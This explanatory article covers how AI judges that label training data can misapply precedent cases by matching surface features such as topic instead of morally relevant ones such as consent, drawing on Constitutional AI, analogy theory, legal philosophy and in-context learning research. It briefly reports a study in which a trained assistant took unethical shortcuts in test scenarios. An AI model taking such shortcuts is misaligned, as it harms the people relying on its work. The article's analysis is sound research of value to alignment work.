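# How AI judges misapply moral precedents by matching surface features

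## What does an AI judge do with precedent cases, and how can it misread them?

An AI judge is a language model that rates or labels conduct or text, often to produce training data for another model. Developers give the judge written principles, and some researchers propose also giving it precedent cases, which describe situations along with their verdicts and sometimes the reasons for them. The judge must then decide which precedents apply to a new case. It may choose a precedent because the topic, wording or kind of people involved are similar, even though the earlier verdict depended on something else, such as whether somebody had consented. If the judge's labels are used as training data, the other model learns the same mistake.

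### How AI feedback works

A language model learns first from a large body of text and later from judgements on its own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older form of this later stage, people compare pairs of answers. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and its scores are the reward for training the first model. AI feedback works the same way, except that a language model, rather than people, compares the answers.

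*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, sets out the steps for judgements about harm. The model in training writes two responses to a prompt. The judge receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the two responses as options A and B. The researchers read off the probability that the judge assigns to each option and rescale the two so that they add up to one:

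$$p_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75 in favour of A. The researchers trained the preference model on 182,831 comparisons labelled this way and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. When the judge reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The researchers then limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, because training on the unrestricted labels made the model's responses more extreme.

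AI judges are attractive because people can write a few principles and leave the labelling to the judge. But if the judge consistently makes the same mistake, the mistake reaches the preference model as a regular pattern in the data, and nothing in the labels marks it as unintended. Label quality also depends on the material. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI labels did about as well as human ones on summaries and ordinary dialogue, and other work in which judges of harmfulness performed close to chance on deliberately adversarial material.

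The method has since spread beyond pairwise labels. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and wrote that Claude itself uses the document to make training data, including rankings of possible responses. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, said in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026 that if the document tells Claude to be ethical, then "ethical" means, in some sense, whatever Claude takes it to mean while producing the data.

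### Why add decided cases to principles

Short principles decide few cases by themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of "respect autonomy", which most people will endorse when asked, perhaps without ever having thought about it. Even if people agree on the phrase, a judge still has to work out what to do when a patient refuses treatment.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, borrows an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in which a rule bans vehicles from a park, and only examples can show what counts as a vehicle. He then compares two AI judges. One has only the words "justice" and "fairness", and applies whatever sense of them it picked up from its training text. The other also has a set of decided cases, looks for the pattern in them and extends it to the new case. Caputo expects the second judge to be more predictable, since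 the people who chose the cases know what is in them. He is arguing about how such a judge ought to work, and he reports no measurements. He also points out that cases depend on rules in turn, because a case contains far more detail than its verdict needs, and some rule or principle has to indicate which details count.

Writers of AI constitutions already use cases on a small scale. Carlsmith advises writers who care about a particular borderline case to include it in the document as an example with the desired verdict, although no set of rules will cover every case. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed whether a body of "case law" might develop under Claude's constitution.

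Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, developed a fuller procedure. They collected 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system and, in six workshops, asked 20 legal experts what would change their view of a suitable answer. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, the experts wanted to know, among other things, whether minors played the games. A language model then wrote variants of each question that changed these factors, and the team planned to have members of the public rate possible answers. A complete entry pairs a case with a judgement about which kinds of answer are appropriate. The team meant the collection to complement written principles, and as of Caputo's 2024 account, nobody had used it to train a model.

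### What the judge's prompt contains

A judge prompt with precedents has five parts: an instruction, the principles, the decided cases, the new case and a format for the answer. Published prompts illustrate most of these parts. The one in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tells the judge to consider only how well each response conforms to a given constitution, to disregard length and fluency, and to declare a tie if the responses are truly similar. The simpler prompt in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) provides a user's prompt, two responses and a constitution, and asks for "A" or "B".

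Neither template has a place for decided cases, but other prompts do. The judge in *Constitutional AI* saw several worked examples before each question, each with its own principle, conversation and pair of responses. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a grader for factual questions. Its prompt lists examples of correct, incorrect and missing answers, then presents a new answer, and its grades fed directly into training rewards. The grader would become a moral judge with precedents if its prompt used descriptions of conduct instead of factual answers and labeled them "wrong" or "acceptable".

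Such a judge relies on in-context learning, meaning it uses examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Developers can therefore swap precedents without retraining the model. But if the prompt lists only cases and verdicts, the judge has to infer what the cases have in common.

A stated reason would narrow that inference, and there is some indirect evidence that reasons matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down an unethical shortcut. Misconduct in similar test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values. These experiments changed the model's weights, so they did not directly test a judge that reads its cases in a prompt. The results are still consistent with the idea that examples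 of good conduct can teach less than intended when they omit the reasons for it.

### Four precedents and two new cases

Suppose a developer gives a judge these four precedents, with verdicts but no reasons. The judge does not see the two middle columns, which are for the reader.

| Precedent | Medical record? | Consent? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: A nurse opens a celebrity's medical record out of curiosity. | Yes | No | Wrong |
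| P2: A clerk gives a patient's medical record to a reporter. | Yes | No | Wrong |
| P3: A teacher reads out a pupil's essay with the pupil's permission. | No | Yes | Acceptable |
| P4: A coach posts match statistics that the player agreed to publish. | No | Yes | Acceptable |

One rule that fits all four is "medical means wrong": conduct is wrong if it involves a medical record and acceptable otherwise. Another is "no consent means wrong": conduct is wrong if the person concerned did not agree to it and acceptable otherwise. Each rule gets four verdicts out of four. No amount of rereading P1 to P4 will separate them, because in this set the medical cases are exactly the cases without consent. (Small case sets often have this defect, for reasons of simple arithmetic.)

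Two new cases do separate the rules.

| New case | "Medical means wrong" | "No consent means wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| A: A nurse opens a patient's medical record at the patient's request to check a dose. | Wrong | Acceptable |
| B: A coach posts a player's private messages without asking. | Acceptable | Wrong |

Nearly everyone would agree with the verdicts in the second column. Consent is a morally relevant feature here, meaning a property that counts for or against the verdict in the case at hand. The medical setting is a surface feature, a property such as topic, wording, setting or type of character that does not itself bear on the verdict. Philosophers and legal theorists disagree about what makes a feature relevant. The setting could well matter in other cases, since medical records are more sensitive than match statistics, but consent decides the verdicts in A and B.

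A judge that calls A wrong because of P1 has made the first kind of error, a **wrongly applied precedent**. It has followed a precedent in a case that closely resembles it but differs in a decisive feature. Both cases include a nurse, a medical record and the verb "opens", but the patient in A asked for the record to be opened. Lawyers would call that a distinction, a relevant difference that weakens the argument for following the precedent.

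Case B shows the opposite failure. P1 and P2 concern people who exposed or pried into someone's private information without permission, and the coach in B does the same. If the judge lets the coach off because B involves no hospital or record, that is a **missed precedent**, a failure to follow a precedent in a case that looks different but shares its decisive features.

A single verdict can contain both errors. A judge that clears the coach in B may have overlooked P1 and P2, and it may also have matched B to P4 because P4 has a coach, a player and a post. Deleting P3 and P4 isolates the error of missing a precedent. None of the remaining precedents looks like B, so a judge that matches by appearance finds none to use, although P1 and P2 still apply.

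The wording of the precedents makes the problem worse. P3 and P4 mention permission explicitly, but in P1 and P2 a reader has to infer the lack of consent from "out of curiosity" and "to a reporter". The phrase "medical record", however, appears in both P1 and P2.

Other rules also fit the four cases, such as "nurses and clerks do wrong, teachers and coaches do not". Caputo describes the same problem in law. When several rules fit the precedents equally well, a human judge chooses among them by appealing to justice, policy or principle. An AI judge could use the written principles in its prompt to choose, but whether they help depends on what they are. "People should control what others learn about them" supports the consent rule, while "Protect medical privacy" does not obviously support it and could push the judge further towards the wrong reading of A.

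A capable current model would probably judge both cases correctly without precedents. Carlsmith stresses how well models already grasp common-sense morality. The example is easy so that the structure of the mistake is visible. Misreading precedents is presumably a danger in cases that the model's own moral sense doesn't settle, which are also the cases where a developer would most want precedents.

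### Other ways to reach the same wrong verdict

A single "wrong" on case A does not show that the judge misapplied P1. The verdict may have been chance, since language models can answer the same question differently when it is repeated or slightly rephrased. If the judge is misapplying P1, the error should recur in other cases with the same surface features. For example, the judge would also condemn a pharmacist who reads a prescription that the customer has just handed over.

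Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent models as judges of whether answers to hard questions were correct. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. But more detailed prompts cut the share of their errors that were wrongful acceptances by 28.9 percentage points. The paper also reports a switch rate, the proportion of items whose verdict changes when one design choice changes. This rate measures instability but doesn't identify its cause.

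The mix of verdicts among the examples can also bias a judge, whatever the examples are about. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small model decide whether answers about videos matched a reference answer. They kept the answers fixed and varied the proportion of "yes" verdicts among the judge's four examples. With three "yes" verdicts and one "no", the judge accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset, against 56.5% for human annotators, and 83% against 63.5% in the other. Three "no" verdicts and one "yes" did not produce a comparable drop. Only one set of examples leaned towards "yes", and the task was far from ethics, so the size of the effect may not carry over to moral judges. This error differs from surface matching because it shifts the judge towards one verdict regardless of what the new case resembles. P1 to P4 avoid its simplest form because they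 contain two verdicts of each kind.

The judge may also have ignored the precedents altogether. This and a missed precedent are hard to tell apart from B alone, because P1 and P2 have no effect either way. Telling them apart requires testing more cases and changing the prompt. If the judge gives the same verdicts when the precedents are removed, or when the precedents' verdicts are reversed, it is not using them. A judge that uses precedents but sometimes misses them will still follow P1 when the new case involves another inquisitive nurse. If the judge calls A wrong even with no precedents in the prompt, it already held that opinion, and P1 is not the cause.

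People can also honestly disagree about the moral question, and they disagree more on some judgements than on others. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate sentences, agreement was 0.86 for how positive a sentence was and 0.68 for how toxic it was, where 1 is perfect agreement. A verdict counts as a misread precedent only where the right answer is reasonably settled, and Feng and colleagues accordingly warn that cases on which people take no firm stance, or which lack key details, may make weak precedents. Someone could hold that a nurse should never open a record on a spoken request, because hospitals need a written trail. That person would also call A wrong, and P1 to P4 could not refute the view. But someone that concerned about authorisation would also condemn the coach in B, whom a judge following "medical means wrong" lets off.

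## What makes two cases morally alike?

We need an account of which similarities between cases matter before we can say that a judge has misapplied a precedent. Psychologists have such an account for analogies in general, and researchers in law and AI have one for legal precedents. These accounts make the errors in cases A and B easier to describe, but they don't explain why consent matters and the word "nurse" doesn't. Philosophers and legal theorists still disagree about that.

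### Surface and structure

On the simplest account, two things are more alike the more features they share and the fewer they don't. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) accepted this for ordinary comparisons but argued that it fails for analogies. "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" and "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" are equally good analogies, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Each analogy depends only on the second number in each pair being twice the first.

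Gentner describes a situation in terms of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An attribute belongs to one object, as in "the record is medical". A relation connects two or more objects, as in "the nurse opens the record". A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as in "the nurse opened the record because the patient asked her to".

To understand an analogy, a person pairs each object $b_i$ in the familiar situation (the base) with an object $t_i$ in the new one (the target), and then carries statements across by three rules:

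$$
\begin{aligned}
A(b_i) &\not\rightarrow A(t_i)\\
R(b_i,b_j) &\rightarrow R(t_i,t_j)\\
R'\big(R_1(b_i,b_j),R_2(b_k,b_l)\big) &\rightarrow R'\big(R_1(t_i,t_j),R_2(t_k,t_l)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

In Gentner's account, people drawing an analogy drop the attributes of objects, try to keep the relations between objects, and prefer relations that belong to a connected system. She calls this last preference the systematicity principle. Her main example compares an atom to the solar system, with the nucleus as the sun and the electrons as planets. People ignore the sun's yellow colour but carry over the planets' motion around it. "The sun is more massive than the planet" and "the sun is hotter than the planet" are both relations, but people carry over only the first, because mass belongs to the same system as attraction and orbit, in which changing one changes the others. Temperature is not part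 of that system.

The same procedure can be used to compare precedent P1, in which a nurse opens a celebrity's medical record out of curiosity, with a new case in which a house-sitter reads the owner's diary out of curiosity. The house-sitter corresponds to the nurse, the diary to the record, and the owner to the celebrity. The comparison leaves out the hospital and the celebrity's fame. In both cases, someone had access to another person's private information for one purpose and used it for another because she was curious.

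A new case can share surface features, structure, both or neither with a precedent. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023), which tests language models on stories, connects Gentner's four combinations to the terms "near" and "far". The table compares one case of each kind with P1.

| Combination | Surface shared? | Structure shared? | New case | Does P1's verdict carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
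| Near analogy | Yes | Yes | A receptionist opens a neighbour's medical record out of curiosity. | Yes |
| Far analogy | No | Yes | A house-sitter reads the owner's diary out of curiosity. | Yes |
| Mere appearance | Yes | No | Case A: a nurse opens a patient's medical record at the patient's request to check a dose. | No |
| No likeness | No | No | A driver parks across two spaces. | No |

A judge that condemns the nurse in A has mistaken a mere-appearance match for a near analogy. A judge that clears the coach in B has missed a far analogy with P2, since the coach and the clerk both shared someone's private information without permission.

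Case A and P1 share a relation, since a nurse opens a record in both, so A does not quite fit Gentner's term "mere appearance". She used it for things that share attributes but hardly any relations, such as a sunflower and the sun. Sourati and colleagues also count isolated relations as surface features, and the table follows them. On their usage, the important difference between A and P1 is the higher-order relation, which is what led the nurse to open the record. She did so out of curiosity in P1 but at the patient's request in A. Whether a case is near or far is also a matter of degree. A dentist's receptionist who looks up a neighbour's file is only slightly further from P1 than a hospital receptionist who does the same.

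People may go wrong when they recall a past case, before they compare it with the new one. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, describes early findings that people often fail to recall a useful past case, and that the cases they do recall tend to share surface features with the new one. She adds that other researchers later disputed these claims.

The rules of structure-mapping depend on the form of statements and ignore their content. Gentner chose this deliberately, arguing that a rule for selecting "appropriate" content would be vague and would misdescribe how people think, because people draw inappropriate analogies as well as good ones. But this means two cases can match closely in structure without being morally alike. A dentist hurts a patient to save a tooth, and a torturer hurts a prisoner to get a name. In both cases one person causes another pain as a means to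 an end, and the causal chain carries over perfectly. A fuller description would show the difference, since the patient agreed to the treatment and benefits from it, but whoever writes that description must already know that agreement and benefit belong in it.

### Precedents as sets of factors

Researchers in law and AI start from case descriptions that already contain the relevant facts. HYPO, a 1980s computer program that generated arguments about trade-secret disputes, represented each case by its "factors". Its successor, CATO, grouped the factors under more abstract concerns. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) restates the approach in definitions precise enough for testing language models.

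A factor $f$ is a legally relevant fact that tends to favour one side, written $s(f)$. In law the sides are the plaintiff and the defendant. For moral cases they can be "wrong" and "acceptable". A case is a pair $(F, o)$, where $F$ is the set of factors present and $o$ is the outcome. A factor is a distinction between a precedent and a new case if it meets either of these conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
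&f\in F_{\text{prec}},\quad f\notin F_{\text{new}},\quad s(f)=o_{\text{prec}}\\
&f\in F_{\text{new}},\quad f\notin F_{\text{prec}},\quad s(f)\neq o_{\text{prec}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The upper line describes lost support, where a fact that favoured the earlier verdict is missing from the new case. The lower line describes new opposition, where the new case contains a fact that favours the other verdict and was absent from the precedent.

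To apply this to A and P1, one lists the factors, records which side each favours and which case it appears in, and checks each against the definition. The precedent's outcome is "wrong".

| Factor | Favours | In P1? | In A? | Distinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information is sensitive | Wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| The person has not consented | Wrong | Yes | No | Yes, lost support |
| The motive is idle curiosity | Wrong | Yes | No | Yes, lost support |
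| The act serves the patient's care | Acceptable | No | Yes | Yes, new opposition |

P1 was wrong partly because there was no consent, but there is consent in A. The nurse's act in A also serves the patient's care, which was not the case in P1, and this favours "acceptable". Someone who cites P1 against the nurse therefore has to answer three distinctions, and can point only to the sensitivity of the information in reply.

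Some differences strengthen a precedent. If a nurse opens a celebrity's record out of curiosity and then sells what she finds, the sale is a new factor, but it supports the verdict "wrong". The sale fails both conditions, and P1 applies even more strongly.

Some distinctions also matter less than they seem to. In CATO's hierarchy, factors support broader concerns, and an advocate can downplay a distinction by finding another fact in the new case that supports the same concern. Suppose a patient agreed to let the nurse open the record, but only after the nurse threatened to delay treatment. The factor "the person has not consented" is strictly missing, but the threat supports the same concern, that the patient had no real control over the record, so the distinction matters little. In A, no other fact supports that concern, so an advocate can emphasise the distinction. Zhang and colleagues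 call a distinction significant if an advocate can emphasise it and cannot downplay it.

The definitions also cover conflicting evidence. Each link in the hierarchy is either strong or weak, and a factor with a weak link to a concern gives it no effective support if an opposing factor has a strong link to the same concern. If the patient sounded hesitant but signed a clear consent form, the hesitation might be weak evidence of lost control, and the form would keep it from counting.

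This makes "relevant difference" precise enough to compute. But job titles and the verb "opens" don't appear in the table because whoever wrote the list of factors left them out. A judge reading P1 as a sentence has to decide for itself which details count as factors. The model also fixes in advance which side each factor favours, an assumption some philosophers reject.

### Where does relevance come from?

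The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to do as he does. The boy can't tell from the act alone whether it matters which hand his father used or where he put the hat. Caputo reads Hart as holding that examples are not enough without rules to guide their interpretation. A judge that sees only cases and verdicts is in much the same position as the boy.

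One answer is that people understand some cases well enough without a general rule. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended this view in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Casuistry is moral reasoning that moves from paradigm cases, in which the verdict is clear, to less clear ones. Its main premise is that people are often surer of a verdict than of any theory that would explain it. Jonsen and Toulmin saw this in the 1970s while working for a US commission on research ethics, whose members often agreed about particular experiments but gave different reasons.

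A casuist would begin with P1 and change its circumstances a little at a time. For example, the celebrity might be unconscious while the nurse looks for allergies, or awake and refusing while the nurse suspects a dangerous drug interaction. At each step the casuist checks whether the reason for the original verdict still holds, and grows less confident as the cases move further from the paradigm. Jonsen and Toulmin's historical example is the medieval ban on charging interest, whose paradigm was a loan to somebody in need. Later casuists allowed a lender to charge a merchant for the profit the lender had given up, because this did not exploit anybody's need. A judge that matched cases by topic would have condemned both arrangements, because both were loans at interest.

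The standard objection to reasoning from paradigms is that a paradigm doesn't come with a list of its important features. A difficult case may resemble two paradigms with opposite verdicts, and a clever reasoner can pick the convenient one. In the 1650s Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of excusing almost anything in this way. People can also bend general principles to suit themselves. A casuist's best reply is that people who share a practice usually know why its paradigms are clear, and can argue openly about which one is closer. This reply works better for a profession with long experience of its cases than for a model reading four sentences that give no reasons.

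In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) makes the related argument about law that people with different fundamental views can agree on a result and on a modest reason for it. One person may care about medical privacy as a matter of autonomy, and another because frightened patients avoid hospitals. Both can accept that staff should open records only for the patient's care or with the patient's permission. They can decide P1 without settling their deeper disagreement, and Sunstein regards leaving it unsettled as a way for diverse people to show each other respect.

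Sunstein's later paper *Analogical Reasoning* (2021) divides analogical reasoning into five steps. A source case has characteristics x, y and z. The target case has x, y and a new characteristic q, and may or may not have z. The law treats the source in a certain way. Some principle explains why. If that principle also covers the target, the law should treat the target in the same way. With P1 as the source, x could be the nurse, y the medical record and z the lack of consent. Case A has x and y, lacks z, and adds the patient's request as q. Whether A should be treated like P1 depends on whether the principle behind P1 concerns y or z, and Sunstein says finding the principle is the hardest step.

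Ronald Dworkin, who defended a role for moral principle in law, thought that this step requires more theory than Sunstein wants to allow. In a 1997 article, *In Praise of Theory*, he argued that an analogy is a way of stating a conclusion, and that theory is needed to reach it. His premise is that examples make sense only in light of the value they serve. Some people take off a head covering to pray and others put one on, and nobody could see that both acts express piety by comparing the acts alone.

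As Caputo explains the theory, Dworkin's ideal judge works in two stages. The judge first collects possible readings of the precedents and discards those that don't fit. To fit, a reading must match the verdicts and also state some principle of justice. The judge then chooses the remaining reading that shows the whole body of law in its best moral light. The rule "medical means wrong" would fail at the first stage. It matches all of P1 to P4, but no recognisable principle of justice makes contact with a medical record wrong in itself. The rule "no consent means wrong" passes both tests.

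Caputo also sets out Sunstein's replies. Sunstein concedes that everything resembles everything else in countless ways, so analogy needs criteria, but he thinks low-level principles can supply them. People revise these principles as they try to make their judgements about particular cases consistent. He gives those judgements priority and is suspicious of any grand principle that conflicts with them. He also denies that high principles restrain judges. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld forced sterilisation by appealing to the general welfare, and added an analogy to vaccination. Sunstein thinks Holmes's mistake was to reason from so broad a principle without testing it against more modest ones.

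Both sides have made concessions. In later work, Sunstein accepted that one must sometimes ask which principle is actually better, which sounds much like Dworkin's view. Dworkin admitted that each judge relies on a somewhat individual conception of law, partly by feel, which is a problem for anyone who wants an AI judge to be predictable.

The legal theorist Larry Alexander (1996), in *Bad beginnings*, calls analogical reasoning in law a "fantasy" and holds that lawyers reason in various other ways. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, take a middle position. They argue that people perceive a similarity first, without deriving it from a rule, but that knowledge, training and experience shape what they perceive. An experienced nurse would presumably see at once that A is unlike P1. If Schauer and Spellman are right, the quality of an analogy depends heavily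 on who draws it, and an AI judge will recognize likeness only as well as its training allows.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy raises a different difficulty, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature counting in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. If you borrowed a book from a friend, you normally have a reason to return it to them. But if you then learn that the friend stole it from a library, Dancy holds, you have no reason at all to return it to the friend. He supports holism by arguing that reasons for belief plainly work this way and that moral reasons are no exception. Looking red is usually evidence that something is red, but it is evidence that the thing is not red if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red.

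The same reversal can occur with precedent P2. In P2, the clerk gives a patient's record to a reporter, and the prospect of publication makes the act worse. If the clerk instead gives the reporter accident figures that the hospital has concealed, the prospect of publication is the main reason in favour of the act. In the factor model, $s(f)$ has only one value for each factor, so "a reporter will publish it" could not be listed as a factor in its current form.

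Critics of Dancy reply that such features are only partly described. The reason for returning the book was that you had borrowed it from its rightful owner, and that always counts in favor of returning it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge add that even if holism is true, there can still be moral principles that include their exceptions. Dancy answers that the friend's ownership is a condition that allows the reason to operate, not part of the reason itself. On either view, a precedent that omits the condition is easier to misapply, so "publishing concealed information about public safety" is a safer entry in a list of factors than "publishing".

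Caputo concludes that Dworkin's and Sunstein's approaches depend on each other, because principles get their content from being applied and analogies get their structure from principles. He pairs Dworkin with *Constitutional AI* and Sunstein with the case collections of Feng and colleagues, and recommends combining the two methods. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would write cases that apply them, and people would decide the cases. When people who chose different principles gave the same answer, they would have reached the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, and it could be used as a precedent.

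Caputo's criticism of the existing case collections concerns who selects the relevant features. Feng and colleagues vary the details that legal experts named, such as users' ages, so a detail that matters only to people outside the expert group never varies. One alternative is to give a model so many decided cases that it could discover the important features from where people's judgments change. Caputo considers this impractical because the cases would have to cover almost every possible situation. He would rather let a language model vary the cases freely and let the important similarities emerge from people's decisions. This might well widen the range of features, but the language model would still select which details change, and people can react only to the changes they see.

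### Fixing the relevant features before a test

Under all of these theories, someone has to decide which features of a case count, and in which direction, before anyone can call a match spurious. A researcher testing an AI judge has to write down those decisions for each case before seeing the judge's verdicts. Otherwise, the claim that surface features misled the judge may mean little more than that the researcher disagreed with the verdict.

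Such a list is still feasible despite the dispute over relevance, because the rival theories often agree about particular cases. A casuist, a follower of Dworkin and a follower of Dancy would all clear the nurse in A, though for different reasons, so A is a reasonable test item. Suppose instead that a clerk gives a reporter one patient's record because it proves that the hospital hid a fatal error. This case would be a poor test item because the patient's privacy conflicts with the safety of others, and thoughtful people will disagree about which matters more.

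Topic and setting are sometimes morally relevant. A dinner guest who mentions that an absent friend has diabetes is perhaps being tactless. If the guest is the friend's nurse and learned of the illness at work, mentioning it breaches professional confidence. The descriptions of the two cases may differ only in a reference to the guest's job, but a judge is right to treat them differently. A test that counted every change in verdict caused by the word "nurse" as an error would penalise the correct answer.

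In Gentner's terms, being a nurse is an attribute, since it describes one person, while being that patient's nurse is a relation. The duty of confidence depends mainly on the relation. Gentner also noted that one can logically rewrite a relation as an attribute, so the description has to reflect how people actually understand the situation. A researcher who lists the factor as "the speaker learned this while caring for the friend" can vary the job title separately. A nurse who heard the news from a neighbour has no such duty, or at most a weaker one, while a physiotherapist who learned it during treatment does have the duty.

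The table of factors lists P1's medical setting as "the information is sensitive", which does count towards "wrong". But the information in A is sensitive too, so this factor cannot distinguish the two cases. Whether something is a surface feature therefore depends on which cases are being compared, and a researcher who applies the label to every mention of a hospital will misjudge some of the cases in which the hospital matters.

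## How does a language model match a new case to the examples in its prompt?

A language model given P1 to P4 in its prompt, with no list of factors to check them against, has to get from their wording to a verdict by in-context learning. Researchers have recently traced that computation in detail for a much simpler task, sorting short sentences into two classes. The model infers a class for each example and for the new sentence, then copies the label of the examples whose class matches the new sentence's. If moral judges work in a similar way, a judge that condemns the nurse in case A may have done the matching correctly but used the wrong class.

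### Early findings

Researchers at first doubted that models use the labels of their examples at all. Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced the labels with random ones. Perhaps the examples only show the model what the task is, such as sorting reviews by sentiment, and the model answers from what it learned in training. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models can follow swapped labels, such as "positive" for a negative review, while smaller ones tend to stick to the usual meanings.

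Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, described a related failure they call the "demonstration shortcut", in which a model relies on what it already associates with the examples rather than on the link between the examples and their labels. They asked GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, to classify news articles as world, sports, business or technology. Two sets of examples had the same labels in the same order, but the articles in one set leaned towards business and those in the other towards sport. Given an article about the video game Grand Theft Auto, which belonged under technology, the model chose "business" after the first set and "sports" after the second. Over a balanced batch of test articles, the average probability of "business" was 0.34 after the business-leaning examples and 0.25 to 0.28 after three other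 sets.

The general character of the examples therefore influenced the answer separately from their labels. A collection of grim precedents might similarly push a moral judge's every verdict towards "wrong", though this result comes from GPT-J, which is far weaker than any model a developer would now choose as a judge.

### A lookup inside the prompt

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) have 3 to 4 billion parameters. A prompt lists up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label. A complaint about cold soup might be labeled "bar", and a pleasant evening with friends "foo". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model supplies the next word. Nothing in its training connects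 "foo" with pleasant evenings, so it can only get the answer from the examples.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long vector of numbers for each token and updates that vector layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head compares a vector at the current token with a vector called the key at each earlier token. The better a key matches, the more the head copies of that token's value, which is a second vector.

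The lookup begins at the label tokens. Each one already encodes which label it is, "foo" or "bar", and this serves as the value. In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads copy the class of the preceding sentence into the label token, where it serves as the key. The token "bar" after the complaint now holds, roughly, both "negative" and "bar".

At the final arrow, other heads identify the class of the new sentence. In Qwen, two heads do much of this classification. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then compare that class with the stored keys and copy the values of the labels that match. If the new sentence is a complaint, the readers collect "bar". Later layers turn the copied values into the model's answer. About two dozen "brake" heads counteract whichever label came last, and without them the model favours that label.

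A model that always copied a label would predict ordinary text badly, since most of it contains no examples. The models avoid this with a gate. Early heads detect whether any label has occurred more than once, and later heads carry that signal to the final arrow. A head's attention must add up to one, so when no label has repeated, the readers put much of theirs on the first token of the prompt, called the attention sink, and copy little of use. The repeat signal shifts attention from the sink to the labels. The models chose the right label only about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. P1 to P4 contain each verdict twice, which would be enough to open such a gate.

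Gao and Gao also trained very small models from scratch to see why a gate would develop. The gate developed only when the training data made copying useless on prompts whose labels never repeated.

### Testing whether the match depends on words

Most of the evidence comes from pairs of prompts that differ in only one place. The researchers copied the activity of chosen components from one prompt into the other and measured how much the answer changed. In one test, they changed a sentence to the opposite class. Copying only the output of twenty readers in Qwen reproduced about 60% of the effect of that change.

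The most important comparison for precedents involves changing the sentences in the examples. In prompts with six examples, the researchers replaced one example's sentence and kept its label. They measured the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. When the new sentence had the same class and length as the original, the margin rose by 0.08 nats (95% interval -0.07 to +0.23), which raises the odds of the correct answer by about 8%. When the new sentence came from the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 nats, which divides those odds by nearly 18.

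In this setting, the model matches an inferred class rather than the example's literal words. Both numbers come from Qwen alone. In SmolLM3 and Llama, a sentence of the other class moved the answer in the same direction, but by only 0.33 and 0.23 nats respectively.

The inferred class can be superficial, however. Some of the prompts used invented words, and the two classes differed only in their endings, "-om" and "-ak". Others divided sentences by topic (animals or food), by language, or by whether they were questions. The same kind of lookup worked for all of these. A judge could ignore the exact wording of P1 and still match case A to it because both are medical.

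### How much attention the matching examples receive

Gao and Gao give a formula for the share $m$ of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels:

$$m=\frac{k\,e^{u}}{k\,e^{u}+(n-k)+r+e^{s}}$$

$n$ is the number of examples, and $k$ is the number whose class matches the new sentence. $u$ is the head's raw score for a matching label, with non-matching labels scored at zero. $s$ is its score for the attention sink, and $r$ is the combined weight of all the other tokens. The softmax turns scores into shares by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. Each non-matching label has weight $e^0=1$, so together they contribute $n-k$ to the denominator.

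Suppose two of the four examples in a prompt match the new case, and use the made-up values $u=2$, $r=3$ and $s=4$. The matching labels then receive 20% of the head's attention. If the gate lowers $s$ to 1, they receive 66%. This three-nat drop in $s$ is realistic, since adding the gate signal lowered the sink's score relative to a matching label by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers.

The researchers fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve examples. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama, and it was also reasonably accurate on prompts with one example per class. It failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where it predicted too much attention for more than 90% of heads. One Qwen head gave the matching labels 0.18 of its attention when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine. Each head seems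 to give matching labels a roughly fixed total share of attention, so each label gets less when there are more of them. If the same holds for AI judges, ten more precedents like P1 would add less than ten times the weight of P1.

The formula applies to any class on which some examples match, whether or not it is the class the developer had in mind.

### Which class would P1 to P4 suggest?

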